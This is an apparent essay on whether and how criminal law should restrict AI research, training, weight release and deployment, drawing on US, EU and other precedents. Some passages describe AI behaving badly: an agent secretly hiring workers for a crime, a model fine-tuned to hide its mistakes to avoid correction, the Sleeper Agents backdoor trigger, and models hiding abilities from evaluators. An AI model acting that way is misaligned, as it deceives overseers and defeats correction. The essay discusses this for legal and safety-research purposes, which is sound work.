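Krook (2026) argues in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that some crimes involving AI would leave nobody to punish. He imagines an AI agent that plans a robbery or a cyberattack and hires people through online job platforms to do small parts of it. These workers do not know what the work is for, the user who started the agent may have asked for something legal, and the developer did not foresee the crime.

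Krook considers five versions of this scenario and asks in each whether the user, the AI agent, the developer and the hired helper would be guilty. Of the 20 answers, one is a clear yes, ten depend on what someone knew, intended or should have noticed, and nine are effectively no. Five of those nine are for the AI agent, which no court can convict, so counting them makes the gap look larger than it is. Three of the remaining four are for developers. Krook thinks it would be particularly hard to prove that a developer foresaw a crime involving many agents, because the agents can interact in so many ways.

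He therefore proposes strict criminal liability for developers in cases of public harm and systemic risk. A developer could be convicted even if it had not foreseen what its agents would do. Following the usual practice would be no defence either, so developers would have a reason to look for precautions that no regulator had thought of.

The main objection to strict liability is that it would punish people who had done nothing wrong. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that the state should punish only people who had the ability and a fair opportunity to obey the law. If a developer takes every known precaution and its model still escapes, it could have avoided the crime only by staying out of the business. A supporter could reply that nobody has to build such models, and that a company that chooses to do so for profit accepts the consequences. That reply is reasonable when a company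 faces a fine, but much less convincing when an employee faces prison.

Canadian law draws a similar line. In 1978 its Supreme Court recognised a class of regulatory offences in which the prosecution proves only the act, but defendants can avoid conviction by proving that they took reasonable care. In 1985 it held that a law without that defence cannot allow imprisonment. Slabe's offence would fall within the 1978 class. He opposes removing the defence, because convicting a company that could prove it had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction expresses and discourage useful work by careful companies. He accepts strict liability for lesser regulatory breaches, such as missing a reporting deadline.

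Prosecutors may also choose the easiest defendant. In 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators had blamed her inattention but also criticised Uber's safety procedures. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the way people with little control over an automated system can be blamed when it fails.

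Vasquez had a duty to watch the road, so she was not blameless. But her case suggests that an AI offence for individuals should be limited to people with the authority to stop a project. Company liability would also help, because prosecutors would not need to find one guilty employee. However, a large company may pay the fine while the managers who ignored the danger keep their jobs. A legislature can reduce both problems by allowing prosecutors to charge the company and any manager who was personally reckless.

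Hindsight can also make an accident look easier to predict than it was. In 1995 Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. About a quarter of those who judged in advance thought it should. Others were told that a flood had happened, and more than half of them thought the city had been negligent not to take the precaution. Strict liability avoids this bias at trial because the jury does not have to decide whether the precautions were reasonable, but this means that careful people can be convicted too.

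Jurors considering the alarm of 27 June would know that agents attacked Hugging Face two weeks later, so they would find it hard to judge the advice by what was known that day. Dated records of what the staff saw would help, but it would be better for the law to specify in advance which signs, such as unauthorised internet access, require a company to stop a test. The jury would then decide whether the company had seen such a sign and continued the test, rather than how likely a disaster had seemed.

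## Whether to forbid research, training, publication or only deployment

An offence of continuing a test after a warning sign applies only to a company that has already built a dangerous model. A legislature could also intervene earlier, while a researcher is still developing a better training method, or later, when a company offers a finished model to the public. Intervening earlier might prevent more harm, but it will also stop more harmless work.

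### Banning research

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, want governments to intervene at the earliest stage, by banning research. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. *Why a research ban?*, a supplement on the book's website, argues that controls on computer chips alone would not be enough. A state can find leading AI projects today because they need enormous numbers of specialised chips. Better algorithms reduce the number needed, so a state that controlled only chips would have to track smaller and smaller groups of them, and perhaps eventually home computers.

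*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the same institute, cites an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given ability fall to a third every year. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations, the most the treaty would allow for any training run. After four years at that rate, a developer would need only one eighty-first as many operations for the same ability, and the same chips would finish in about nine days. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone cut the operations needed to about a seventh, and methods unlike today's might need far less computing power.

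Continued research would therefore weaken a ban on large training runs. If the government kept lowering the size limit to compensate, the ban would eventually cover hobbyists.

One objection to banning research is that a new idea leads to harm only through what other people later choose to do with it. The inventor may not foresee those choices. For example, "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, tested it mainly on translating between languages.

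The same discovery can also make AI both safer and more dangerous. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems from people's judgements of their behaviour, partly to make them do what people want. OpenAI later used the method to train ChatGPT, whose success intensified the race to build more powerful models. A censor in 2017 would have had to classify as either safety research or a step towards superintelligence a paper that was arguably both.

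Policing research would also be intrusive. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance, including search warrants, sting operations, lie detectors, software that monitors researchers' work computers, and official review of papers before publication. Scher cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100 chips, or their equivalent, for around half of the innovations used in two well-known models. He considers groups of chips that small effectively undetectable, so investigators would have to watch people instead. He warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

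Some features of AI research would make a ban on it somewhat easier to enforce. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so a secret project would eventually need more chips and become easier to find. Scher also estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier research, but he expects AI systems to take over much of the work. Monitoring those systems would raise fewer legal objections than monitoring people, but a copy running on a small private computer would be hard to find.

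In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a ban today would be much less invasive than one in ten years, when a laptop might be enough to develop AI. This supports restricting large data centres early, but it is a weaker argument for banning ideas, because researchers can already develop many of them with very little hardware.

Nobody knows how much research a ban would prevent. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that making it illegal to publish clever new algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9 per cent of people. Scher's guess, which he calls speculative, is that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If everyone contributed equally, his guess would leave 10 to 100 times as much research as theirs.

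The draft treaty's ban is meant to be narrow. It restricts research that would materially advance the world towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify, and it encourages work on particular applications such as drug discovery. An international body would decide which restricted research to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring, and researchers could ask it where the boundaries were. But governments would also have to stop people from assisting prohibited research, including by funding, teaching or publishing. A criminal law that copied this rule could send a lecturer to prison for explaining a method to students.

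### Banning large training runs

A ban on large training runs applies when a dangerous model is created. It would cover the directors of the invented laboratory, whose model never left the building, whereas a ban on deployment might not. Investigators could also look for physical evidence, since a large run needs a data centre and a great deal of electricity.

The draft treaty would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. At $2 per chip per hour and the chip speed assumed earlier for the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, runs at these limits would cost about $1.4 million and $14,000. Most students would never reach the lower limit. The main loss would be the useful work larger models could do. A limit based only on size would stop a hospital group from training a large model to read scans, even if the model could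 do nothing else.

### American law on publishing research

A ban on publishing algorithms would stop other developers from copying them, but a company could still use its own discoveries in private. Leading companies already keep many of their methods secret, so the ban would mostly affect universities and developers that share their work. Other scientists would also lose the chance to find mistakes in unpublished methods, including safety methods.

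In the United States, the ban would have to satisfy the First Amendment's protection of speech. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software is speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how courts might apply the amendment to AI. MIRI describes the analysis as a starting point on a subject outside its team's expertise.

The closest case on algorithms is *Bernstein v. United States*. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle in the early 1990s. The government classed such software as a munition, so he needed a licence to publish it where foreigners could read it. In 1996 a federal district court held that source code, the text that programmers write and read, is speech. An appeal court agreed in 1999 and ruled against the licensing scheme. It later withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, but the government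 relaxed the rules before the rehearing could take place. Other courts can therefore use the decision as a guide but are not bound by it.

Mark and Scher interpret the appeal court's decision as not protecting object code, the version of a program that a machine runs, because such code does not communicate with people. They apply the same distinction to AI. Engineers write training algorithms, discuss them and teach them to students, so the First Amendment probably protects them, especially in universities. It probably does not protect model weights, because they are billions of numbers that nobody reads.

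That distinction would suit a legislature worried about dangerous releases, since people can run weights directly. It may not survive every legal challenge, because scientists also share weights so that colleagues can study them. But courts have allowed some restrictions on code even when they considered the code speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order that stopped a magazine from posting a program for breaking DVD copy protection. The order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

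Mark and Scher think courts would treat the text a model produces as speech by the person using it, and that readers have a right to receive it. If so, a law that requires a model to refuse questions about biological weapons restricts speech on a particular subject, and the government may have to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A rule that applies regardless of subject has to meet an easier test.

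They find support in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a criminal ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful skills such as using international law. The government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent. But the Court stressed that the ban did not cover people who spoke independently of those groups, so a researcher who publishes openly is in a much stronger position than someone who trains a terrorist organisation.

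### Secret research and the hydrogen bomb

A law that let officials classify AI research as secret would be particularly hard to defend. A court order forbidding a journal to publish a discovery would be a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech in advance, and American courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher take their test from one of the opinions in that case, which would allow a prior restraint only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

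A district court thought the government had met that standard in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had used only unclassified sources, but under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons design is secret from the moment anyone produces it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The judge blocked the article, reasoning that the right to speak is worth nothing to people who have died in a nuclear war. About six months later, while an appeal was pending, another newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. The government dropped the case, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right.

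A lawyer for an AI researcher would point out that in 1979 everyone knew what hydrogen bombs could do. Nobody has comparable evidence that publishing a particular training algorithm would surely cause a catastrophe.

Mark and Scher nevertheless see the Atomic Energy Act as a useful precedent. It covers research by universities and private companies, and lets officials release information that no longer presents an undue risk. The Act makes it a crime to pass on secret data with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign country, and a lesser crime to do so with reason to believe that the data will be used in that way. A scientist who publishes an algorithm for her colleagues intends neither, although she may have reason to believe that foreign laboratories will benefit. In writing an AI secrecy law, Congress would have to decide whether that is enough to imprison her. Congress would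 need to pass a new law because no existing agency has clear authority to classify private AI research.

Congress could instead punish researchers after they publish. The presumption against prior restraints would not apply, because it concerns orders issued before publication. In the Pentagon Papers case, Justice Byron White voted against stopping the newspapers but suggested that prosecutors might be able to charge them afterwards. A court would still apply strict scrutiny, because the offence would punish people for the content of what they wrote. A cautious scientist who expected 20 years in prison for publishing would also stay silent, even without a court order.

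A licensing requirement for model releases could also count as a prior restraint if a court treated release as speech. Mark and Scher think it would survive a legal challenge if the standards were clear, officials decided promptly, applicants could appeal to a court, and the government had to justify a refusal. The last condition conflicts with strong versions of the precautionary principle, which put the burden of proof on developers. A legislature that wants developers to bear that burden should therefore impose it for training runs and perhaps weights, where the speech argument is weaker, rather than for papers.

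### Scientific freedom in Europe

Article 13 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union protects research directly by providing that "the arts and scientific research shall be free of constraint". A scientist who relied on it would not have to show that an experiment was a form of speech, so it could protect a training run that communicated nothing.

Article 52 allows a law to restrict the right if the law respects the essence of the right, serves a recognised public interest and is proportionate. A court reviewing a criminal ban would ask whether a milder measure, such as a licence, would have worked as well. This test gives a government more room than the American presumption against prior restraints, but a ban on a whole field could be harder to justify than a ban on a particular kind of experiment.

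The Charter binds EU institutions, but it binds member states only when they apply EU law. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice relied partly on Article 13 when it ruled against a Hungarian law that had led the Central European University to move most of its teaching from Budapest to Vienna. A purely national ban on AI research would instead have to satisfy the country's own constitution. Germany's constitution also protects research, but in 2010 its Federal Constitutional Court upheld strict rules on genetically modified plants that applied to scientists as well as farmers. The court gave weight to the uncertainty about the plants' long-term effects. The rules regulated how scientists conducted experiments but left them free to publish the results.

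### Banning only release or deployment

A ban on releasing the weights of dangerous models would prevent an irreversible step while leaving researchers free to publish ideas. Outside scientists would lose some independence, because they could study a powerful model only with its owner's permission. A legislature could reduce this loss by requiring developers to give approved researchers access.

A ban on deployment alone would interfere least with science. Developers could train and study whatever they liked, and officials could examine a finished model before customers used it. But the developer would already possess a dangerous model, which thieves might steal or testers might let escape. Scher and colleagues would rather prevent anyone from building a model that is dangerous merely to run. They argue that once one exists, governments have to control how people use computers as well as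 how they train models.

### Exemptions

Safety researchers sometimes have to create the behaviour they want to prevent. Mark and Scher cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code. The model also became more malicious and deceptive in conversations unrelated to code. Developers could produce such a model by accident, and they know to look for this problem because researchers were free to produce it deliberately.

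Lawmakers could exempt certain institutions, as New York does for academic research at accredited colleges. Such an exemption is easy to apply but has little to do with danger. It could protect a university that trains a hazardous model while leaving out a careful non-profit.

Legislators could also exempt certain purposes. The EU's AI Act does not apply to models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A similar exemption from a criminal ban would protect genuine safety work, but a company could describe almost any training run as research until it launched a product.

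An exemption for small experiments would protect most academics without anyone having to examine their motives, but it would also undermine a ban on research into better algorithms. A threshold of 10^22 operations would exempt around half of the innovations Scher discusses, since developers needed only about a tenth of that much computing for them.

Independent evaluators need their own exemption because they have to work on the largest models. They often fine-tune a model to find out what it can do, since it may hide an ability or refuse to use it. Read literally, the pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would let a developer fine-tune an advanced system to remove a dangerous ability, but would not let an evaluator fine-tune one to check for that ability. Britain's proposed defence for authorised testers of image models is a better approach.

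Prior approval is the most flexible option because an official can look at the experiment itself, but it can be slow. Mark and Scher calculate that an American agency may need more than 200 days to get permission for a new application form, unless Congress exempts it from the usual procedure. A legislature could let small projects begin if the authority has not objected within, say, 30 days.

### A team that trains a deceptive model

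Suppose four researchers at a small non-profit want to know whether a new detector can tell when an AI model is lying to its supervisors. They download a public model with 7 billion weights and fine-tune it on examples in which it hides its mistakes to avoid correction. This takes about 4 × 10^17 operations, or less than twenty minutes on one H100 chip. They then compare the detector's results for the deceptive model and the original. In a related experiment, Anthropic's 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents* trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024.

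Suppose the law makes it a crime to recklessly develop any AI system that deceives people to escape oversight, "or can easily be modified" to do so. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act includes this kind of deception in its list of forbidden abilities, and the wording about modification resembles the definition of superintelligence in Sanders and Casar's first summary. The four researchers would be guilty, although their model is too weak to endanger anyone.

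The requirement of recklessness would not protect the safety researchers, who know that the model is deceptive because they trained it to be. A large laboratory whose model had accidentally learned to deceive could say that it had not noticed, so the offence would be easier to prove against the researchers. If twenty minutes of training can make the public model deceptive, the words about modification mean that its developer may have committed the crime too, along with the developers of most other language models.

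The simplest fix is to require the prosecution to also prove that the system had a specified ability to cause serious harm, such as breaking into protected networks. The team's model would not meet this requirement, so a prosecutor would have no reason to charge them.

A research defence would be less reassuring. The team could escape conviction by showing that it had a genuine research purpose, kept the model on an isolated computer and deleted it afterwards. But the police could still arrest its members and seize their equipment, and some researchers would choose another subject rather than depend on winning at trial.

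A licence would settle whether researchers could do the work before they began. For small experiments, it could be a general permit that requires the team to register its plan, keep the model offline, not publish the weights and report any escape. The crime would then be working without a permit or knowingly breaking its conditions.

An exemption based on size would need careful drafting. The team's own training was tiny, but the public model's original developer might have used 8 × 10^22 operations, which is above a limit of 10^22. If the law counts the original training, the team is not exempt. If it ignores the original training, it also exempts someone who spends $200 removing the safeguards from a far more powerful model. The possible exemptions would have these results:

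| Exemption | The four researchers | An evaluator testing a leading model | A company training a huge model "for safety research" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accredited universities** | Not exempt | Exempt only if at a university | Not exempt |
| **Research purpose** | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt if the court believes it |
| **Under 10^22 operations, counting only new training** | Exempt | Usually exempt | Not exempt |
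| **Under 10^22 operations, counting all training** | Not exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt |
| **Licence** | Exempt under a general permit | Exempt with individual approval | Exempt only if officials approve the run |

A licence gives the most sensible results in all three cases, provided that the licensing authority is competent and quick.

### Creating artificial persons

Some people might want to forbid creating certain AI systems for the systems' own sake, even if these endangered nobody. Chomanski (2023), in *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?*, imagines an AI with the same moral status as a human, whose programmers have given it an extremely strong desire to serve people. Serving makes it very happy, and it can resist the desire only with great effort. Chomanski accepts that creating such a servant may well be wrong but argues that it should not generally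 be a crime.

Chomanski starts from Mill's harm principle. The servant has a life worth living and would not exist if the programmers had not built it, so it is hard to say that they harmed it. But he thinks his conclusion holds even if they did. He compares them to a professor who gives a trusting student one-sided career advice because he wants her to continue his work. The professor behaves badly, but locking him up would be excessive. Slipping the student a mind-control pill would be much worse, because it would override values she already had. The programmers cannot do this to the servant, which had no values before they built it.

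Chomanski makes a similar argument against people who believe that the state may punish immoral conduct even when it harms nobody. He gives the example of parents who have a child only because they want a farmhand and who raise him to be obedient. They may fail to respect the child's dignity, but it would be wrong for a neighbour to lock them in her barn for a year. Chomanski would rather respond to such wrongs with public criticism, a refusal to do business, or the withdrawal of public funds.

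A neighbour has no authority to imprison anybody, so readers of these examples may be objecting to the kidnapping rather than to punishment. Chomanski replies that the response would seem just as excessive from a police chief. His reply is convincing for bad career advice, but less so for a company that could make a million copies of its servant. He also thinks it would be excessive to lock up a professor who ignored an order to stop advising students. If he is right, his argument counts against criminal penalties for ignoring an order here, as well as against a direct ban. Duff and Marshall would say that breaking a fair rule is a wrong in itself, but people who agree with Chomanski would deny that this rule was fair.

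Chomanski allows a possible exception for extreme servility. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza describe a servant that would gladly burn off its legs to make its owner smile. He doubts that lawmakers could agree on what counts as extreme, so he suggests a deliberately vague offence that different communities could interpret differently. An American court might well strike down such a law as too vague.

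His argument also depends on the servant being happy. It does not protect a programmer who knowingly creates an artificial person that spends its whole existence in pain, which would be a serious harm even under Mill's principle. But to convict the programmer, prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the system could feel pain, and scientists have no agreed test for that.

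## What happened when other research was made criminal

Legislatures have already made some work on weapons, human embryos, dangerous pathogens and encryption punishable by prison. The results give some idea of how a criminal ban on AI research might turn out. The evidence is limited, because people who break such laws hide it and nobody knows what scientists would have done without the laws.

### Nuclear weapons

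The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 reserves the development of atomic weapons for the government. The U.S. Code makes it an offence for anyone else, anywhere in the world, to "knowingly participate in the development of" such a weapon. The sentence is 25 years to life in prison, or mandatory life if the offence causes a death.

Sanders and Casar's comparison between their bill's 20-year maximum and nuclear penalties is wrong for the central offence, because the shortest sentence for helping to build a bomb is five years longer than the longest sentence in their bill. The comparison works better for some lesser offences, which are in the U.S. Code's chapter on atomic energy and the U.S. Code's title on crimes:

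| Conduct | Fault | Prison term |
|---|---|---|
| **Taking part in developing an atomic weapon** | Knowledge | 25 years to life |
| **Helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme** | Wilful participation or knowing support | Up to 20 years |
| **Possessing or moving nuclear material unlawfully, in dangerous circumstances** | Intention | Up to 20 years, or life in some cases of death or serious injury |
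| **Running a reactor or holding bomb material without a licence** | Wilfulness | Up to 10 years, or life if the offender meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation |
| **Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act** | Recklessness | Up to 20 years |

The sponsors' bill carries a lighter sentence than the central nuclear offence but requires less knowledge for a conviction. A physicist who helps to build a bomb knows what it is, whereas the directors of the invented laboratory only suspected a danger. The closest nuclear equivalent to training a large model without approval is running a reactor without a licence, for which the usual maximum sentence is half the maximum in the AI bill.

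Another part of the Act would be a better model for AI. It applies to directors and employees of firms that build nuclear facilities or supply their components. They face daily fines or up to two years in prison if they knowingly and wilfully break a safety rule and the violation seriously impairs a basic component, or could have if nobody had noticed. Prosecutors do not have to wait for an accident or estimate its probability, because the rule already specifies what the firm had to do.

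Prosecutions for developing a nuclear weapon are very rare. Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, a physicist who had worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, offered his help to an undercover FBI agent posing as a Venezuelan official. Georgetown Law's *United States v. Mascheroni (D.N.M.) (indictment re classified nuclear weapons data)* reports that prosecutors charged him and his wife with attempting to take part in developing an atomic weapon and with passing on classified data. His wife received a year and a day, according to the Justice Department's *Former Los Alamos National Laboratory Worker Sentenced for Violating Atomic Energy Act* (2014). The department's *U.S. Sentencing Memorandum as to P.L. Mascheroni* (2015) reports that a judge sentenced him to five years for offences relating to the data. Handing over a secret document is easier to prove than helping to develop a bomb when no bomb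 is being built.

No private group is known to have built a nuclear weapon, but the scarcity of materials probably explains this better than the threat of prison. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. They produced a credible design in about three years. A terrorist group with the same design would still have needed plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes a large industrial plant.

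Criminal law has had much less effect on governments. In the 1970s the engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took designs for uranium centrifuges from the Netherlands to Pakistan. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not received a proper summons. By then he was running a uranium enrichment laboratory for the Pakistani government, which tested nuclear bombs in 1998.

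### Chemical weapons and the woman with the burnt thumb

Under the U.S. Code, anyone who knowingly develops, produces, possesses or uses a chemical weapon can go to prison for any number of years. If someone dies, the sentence is death or life imprisonment. The law exempts people with official authority, and an innocent person who tries to destroy or seize a weapon in an emergency.

The U.S. Code's definition of a chemical weapon covers almost any chemical that can kill or injure, unless the person has it for a permitted purpose such as industry or research. The Code also defines a "precursor" as any reactant that takes part at any stage in producing a toxic chemical. This includes many ordinary industrial substances, so honest manufacturers depend on the exception for permitted purposes. Published accounts of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act mention no comparably broad exception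 to its ban on "precursor" abilities.

Federal prosecutors read the chemical weapons law literally in the case of Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania (Congressional Research Service, 2014). After Bond learned that her husband had made another woman pregnant, she repeatedly put toxic chemicals on the woman's mailbox, front doorknob and car door handles. According to SCOTUSblog's *Bond v. United States*, the only injury was a minor burn, which the woman easily treated with water. Prosecutors still charged Bond with possessing a chemical weapon. She pleaded guilty while keeping her right to appeal, and the trial judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

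In 2014 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed Bond's conviction. Chief Justice John Roberts held that Congress had not meant the statute to cover a local assault, and he objected to a "massive federal anti-poisoning regime". Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but thought the statute plainly covered what Bond had done. He would have held that Congress had no power to punish it.

Bond had a recognisable victim and had committed a recognisable crime under state law. A student who fine-tunes a model at home may have no such victim and have committed no other crime, so a broad AI offence could produce weaker cases than Bond's. Bond also waited almost seven years after her indictment for the Supreme Court to narrow the law. Marquette Law School's *Bond v. United States* (2014) notes that few defendants face prosecution under this statute, so courts have had few other chances to correct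 it.

Japan had no law specifically against making sarin, a nerve gas, when the religious group Aum Shinrikyo was producing it. Police found traces of sarin in soil near the group's main site in late 1994. In March 1995 members released the gas on the Tokyo underground and killed more than a dozen people. Parliament made producing sarin a crime the following month. If it had already been a crime, the police would have had a reason to search the site before the attack, whether or not the threat of prison would have deterred the group.

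The Chemical Weapons Convention requires governments to forbid chemical weapons within their borders and admit international inspectors. In 2023, the treaty's enforcement body confirmed that member states had destroyed all their declared stocks. But international investigators found that Syria's air force had continued to use sarin and chlorine after the country joined in 2013.

### Biological weapons

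The U.S. Code makes it a crime, with a maximum sentence of life in prison, to knowingly develop, produce or stockpile a biological agent for use as a weapon. Knowingly possessing a type or quantity of agent that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies carries up to ten years, and knowingly possessing a listed agent without registration carries up to five. Congress declared in 1990 that it did not intend its biological weapons law to restrict peaceful research.

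The five-year offence enforces registration, so a scientist can avoid it by registering. The prosecution has to prove which agent the scientist had and that she was not registered, but not that the agent endangered anybody. The general permit suggested earlier for small AI safety experiments would work similarly.

Smallpox has its own offence, with a minimum sentence of 25 years for anyone who knowingly makes or possesses the virus without government authority. The definition includes any derivative of the main smallpox virus with more than 85 per cent of its gene sequence. Despite this exact figure, some virologists feared that the definition covered related viruses, including the one in the smallpox vaccine, until Justice Department lawyers adopted a narrower reading in 2008. A similar threshold would work even less well for AI, since a short fine-tuning run can remove a model's safeguards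 while leaving most of its weights nearly unchanged.

Prosecutors have used the biological weapons statute mostly against people who had plainly done something wrong. In 2014, a court sentenced James Dutschke to 25 years in prison for posting letters containing the poison ricin to President Obama and others. Cases against scientists have been less straightforward. In January 2003, Thomas Butler, who studied plague at Texas Tech University, reported that 30 vials of the bacteria were missing. A jury acquitted him of lying to the FBI but convicted him of financial offences and of sending plague samples to Tanzania without the proper permit, and he received two years in prison. Many colleagues protested, and some may have concluded that reporting a missing sample was risky.

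In a 2010 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Dias and colleagues compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after Congress tightened the rules in 2001 and 2002. The number of papers and scientists rose, but so did government funding, and each million dollars produced only a fifth to a half as many papers as before. More authors also left this research than left research on a bacterium that the rules did not cover. The new rules may have made the work slower and more expensive, although a sudden increase in funding can also reduce the number of papers per dollar.

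The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty had no inspection system, and the Russian government did not admit to the programme until 1992. Biological materials are also becoming easier to make. In 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, for about $100,000 from DNA ordered by post.

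### Embryo research and human cloning

In Britain, a scientist needs a licence under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 to create a human embryo outside the body or use one in research. Working without a licence carries up to two years in prison. Keeping an embryo for more than 14 days carries up to ten years, and no licence can allow it. The prosecution doesn't have to prove intention, but people working under a licence have a defence if they show they took all reasonable steps to obey the law.

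No researcher seems to have been prosecuted for breaking the limit. The limit is easy to understand and check, because a laboratory can record the day on which it created an embryo. For 25 years it also barely restricted scientists' work, since nobody could keep an embryo alive that long. In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York kept embryos for 12 or 13 days and then stopped. The New York team would not have committed a federal crime by continuing, so its decision shows that professional agreement can be enough on its own. Support for the limit weakened once it began to prevent experiments, and Britain's regulator recommended in 2024 that Parliament extend it to 28 days.

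The 1990 Act also became outdated because it described an embryo in terms of fertilisation, which cloning does not involve. In November 2001 the High Court ruled that the Act therefore did not cover cloned embryos, and within three weeks Parliament had made it a crime to implant one in a woman. Higher courts later disagreed and held that the original Act had covered cloned embryos all along. An AI law written around one training method could have a similar gap when developers find another, and a court might be unwilling to fill it in a criminal case.

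Germany's Embryo Protection Act, also passed in 1990, leaves much less room for research. Using an embryo for any purpose other than its own preservation carries up to three years in prison, and cloning a human embryo carries up to five. Prosecutors must prove intent. Stem-cell research continued, but with cells from embryos destroyed in other countries instead. Since 2002 German scientists have been able to import these cells if the foreign laboratory obtained them before a cut-off date.

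A Berlin doctor who had checked embryos for serious genetic disorders before implanting them reported himself to find out whether this was a crime under the German law. The Federal Court of Justice upheld his acquittal in 2010, and parliament then passed specific rules on such tests. The doctor had to risk prison to get an answer, whereas a British doctor could have asked the licensing authority.

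Canada's Assisted Human Reproduction Act of 2004 combined licensing with criminal bans. People who clone a human being, make genetic changes that children can inherit or grow an embryo outside the body for more than 14 days face up to ten years in prison. The federal parliament writes Canada's criminal law, while the provinces regulate most medicine. Quebec challenged the licensing system, and in 2010 a divided Supreme Court struck down most of it because it regulated medicine rather than preventing a criminal wrong. The main bans survived because Quebec had not challenged them.

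The federal agency that was supposed to issue the licences closed in 2012. Canadian scientists still faced the prison terms, but the office that could have approved their work was gone. American AI developers would be in a similar position if Congress passed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and never funded its new department. The first known conviction under the Canadian act did not involve research. In 2013 the owner of a fertility agency and her company were fined $60,000 after she pleaded guilty to buying eggs and paying surrogate mothers.

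Nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a person, either in countries that forbid it or in the United States, which has no federal ban. The House of Representatives passed bills in 2001 and 2003 with prison terms of up to ten years, but the Senate passed neither. Some states have their own bans. Even so, the main obstacles to human cloning are probably that cloned animals often die or have serious defects, that most scientists consider trying it on people indefensible, and that few people want a cloned child.

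### He Jiankui

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. Official Chinese guidelines already forbade implanting edited embryos, but breaking them was not itself a crime. In December 2019 a court instead convicted He and two colleagues of practising medicine without a licence. It found that they had forged ethics review documents. He received three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, then about $430,000.

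China's legislature then made it a crime to implant a cloned or edited human embryo. Since March 2021, offenders can go to prison for up to three years in serious cases and seven in especially serious ones. The offence does not require injury to the child, and it does not cover scientists who edit embryos without implanting them.

That boundary is much easier to apply than a ban on dangerous AI research. Implanting an embryo is a single act that a doctor performs on a patient, and everyone involved knows whether it has happened. An AI model can become dangerous gradually during training, without anyone choosing the moment. Releasing a model's weights is more like implanting an embryo, because it is also deliberate and irreversible.

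No other scientist has publicly claimed to have produced a baby from an edited embryo. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he planned to do so, but he held back after his country's health ministry called it premature. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that an American start-up called Preventive had considered doing such work in the United Arab Emirates. If it did, that would test whether bans in a few countries can prevent the research once investors are willing to fund it.

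### Experiments that make pathogens more dangerous

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. This was gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. The teams wanted to learn which mutations might start a pandemic, but an accident with an altered virus could also start one. In January 2012, leading flu researchers agreed to pause the experiments for 60 days, and the pause lasted a year.

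The US government intervened mainly through its grants. In October 2014 it paused funding for experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, but scientists with private money could legally continue. The pause affected 21 projects, ten of which the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later allowed to resume. In December 2017 the NIH ended the pause and began reviewing risky proposals one at a time.

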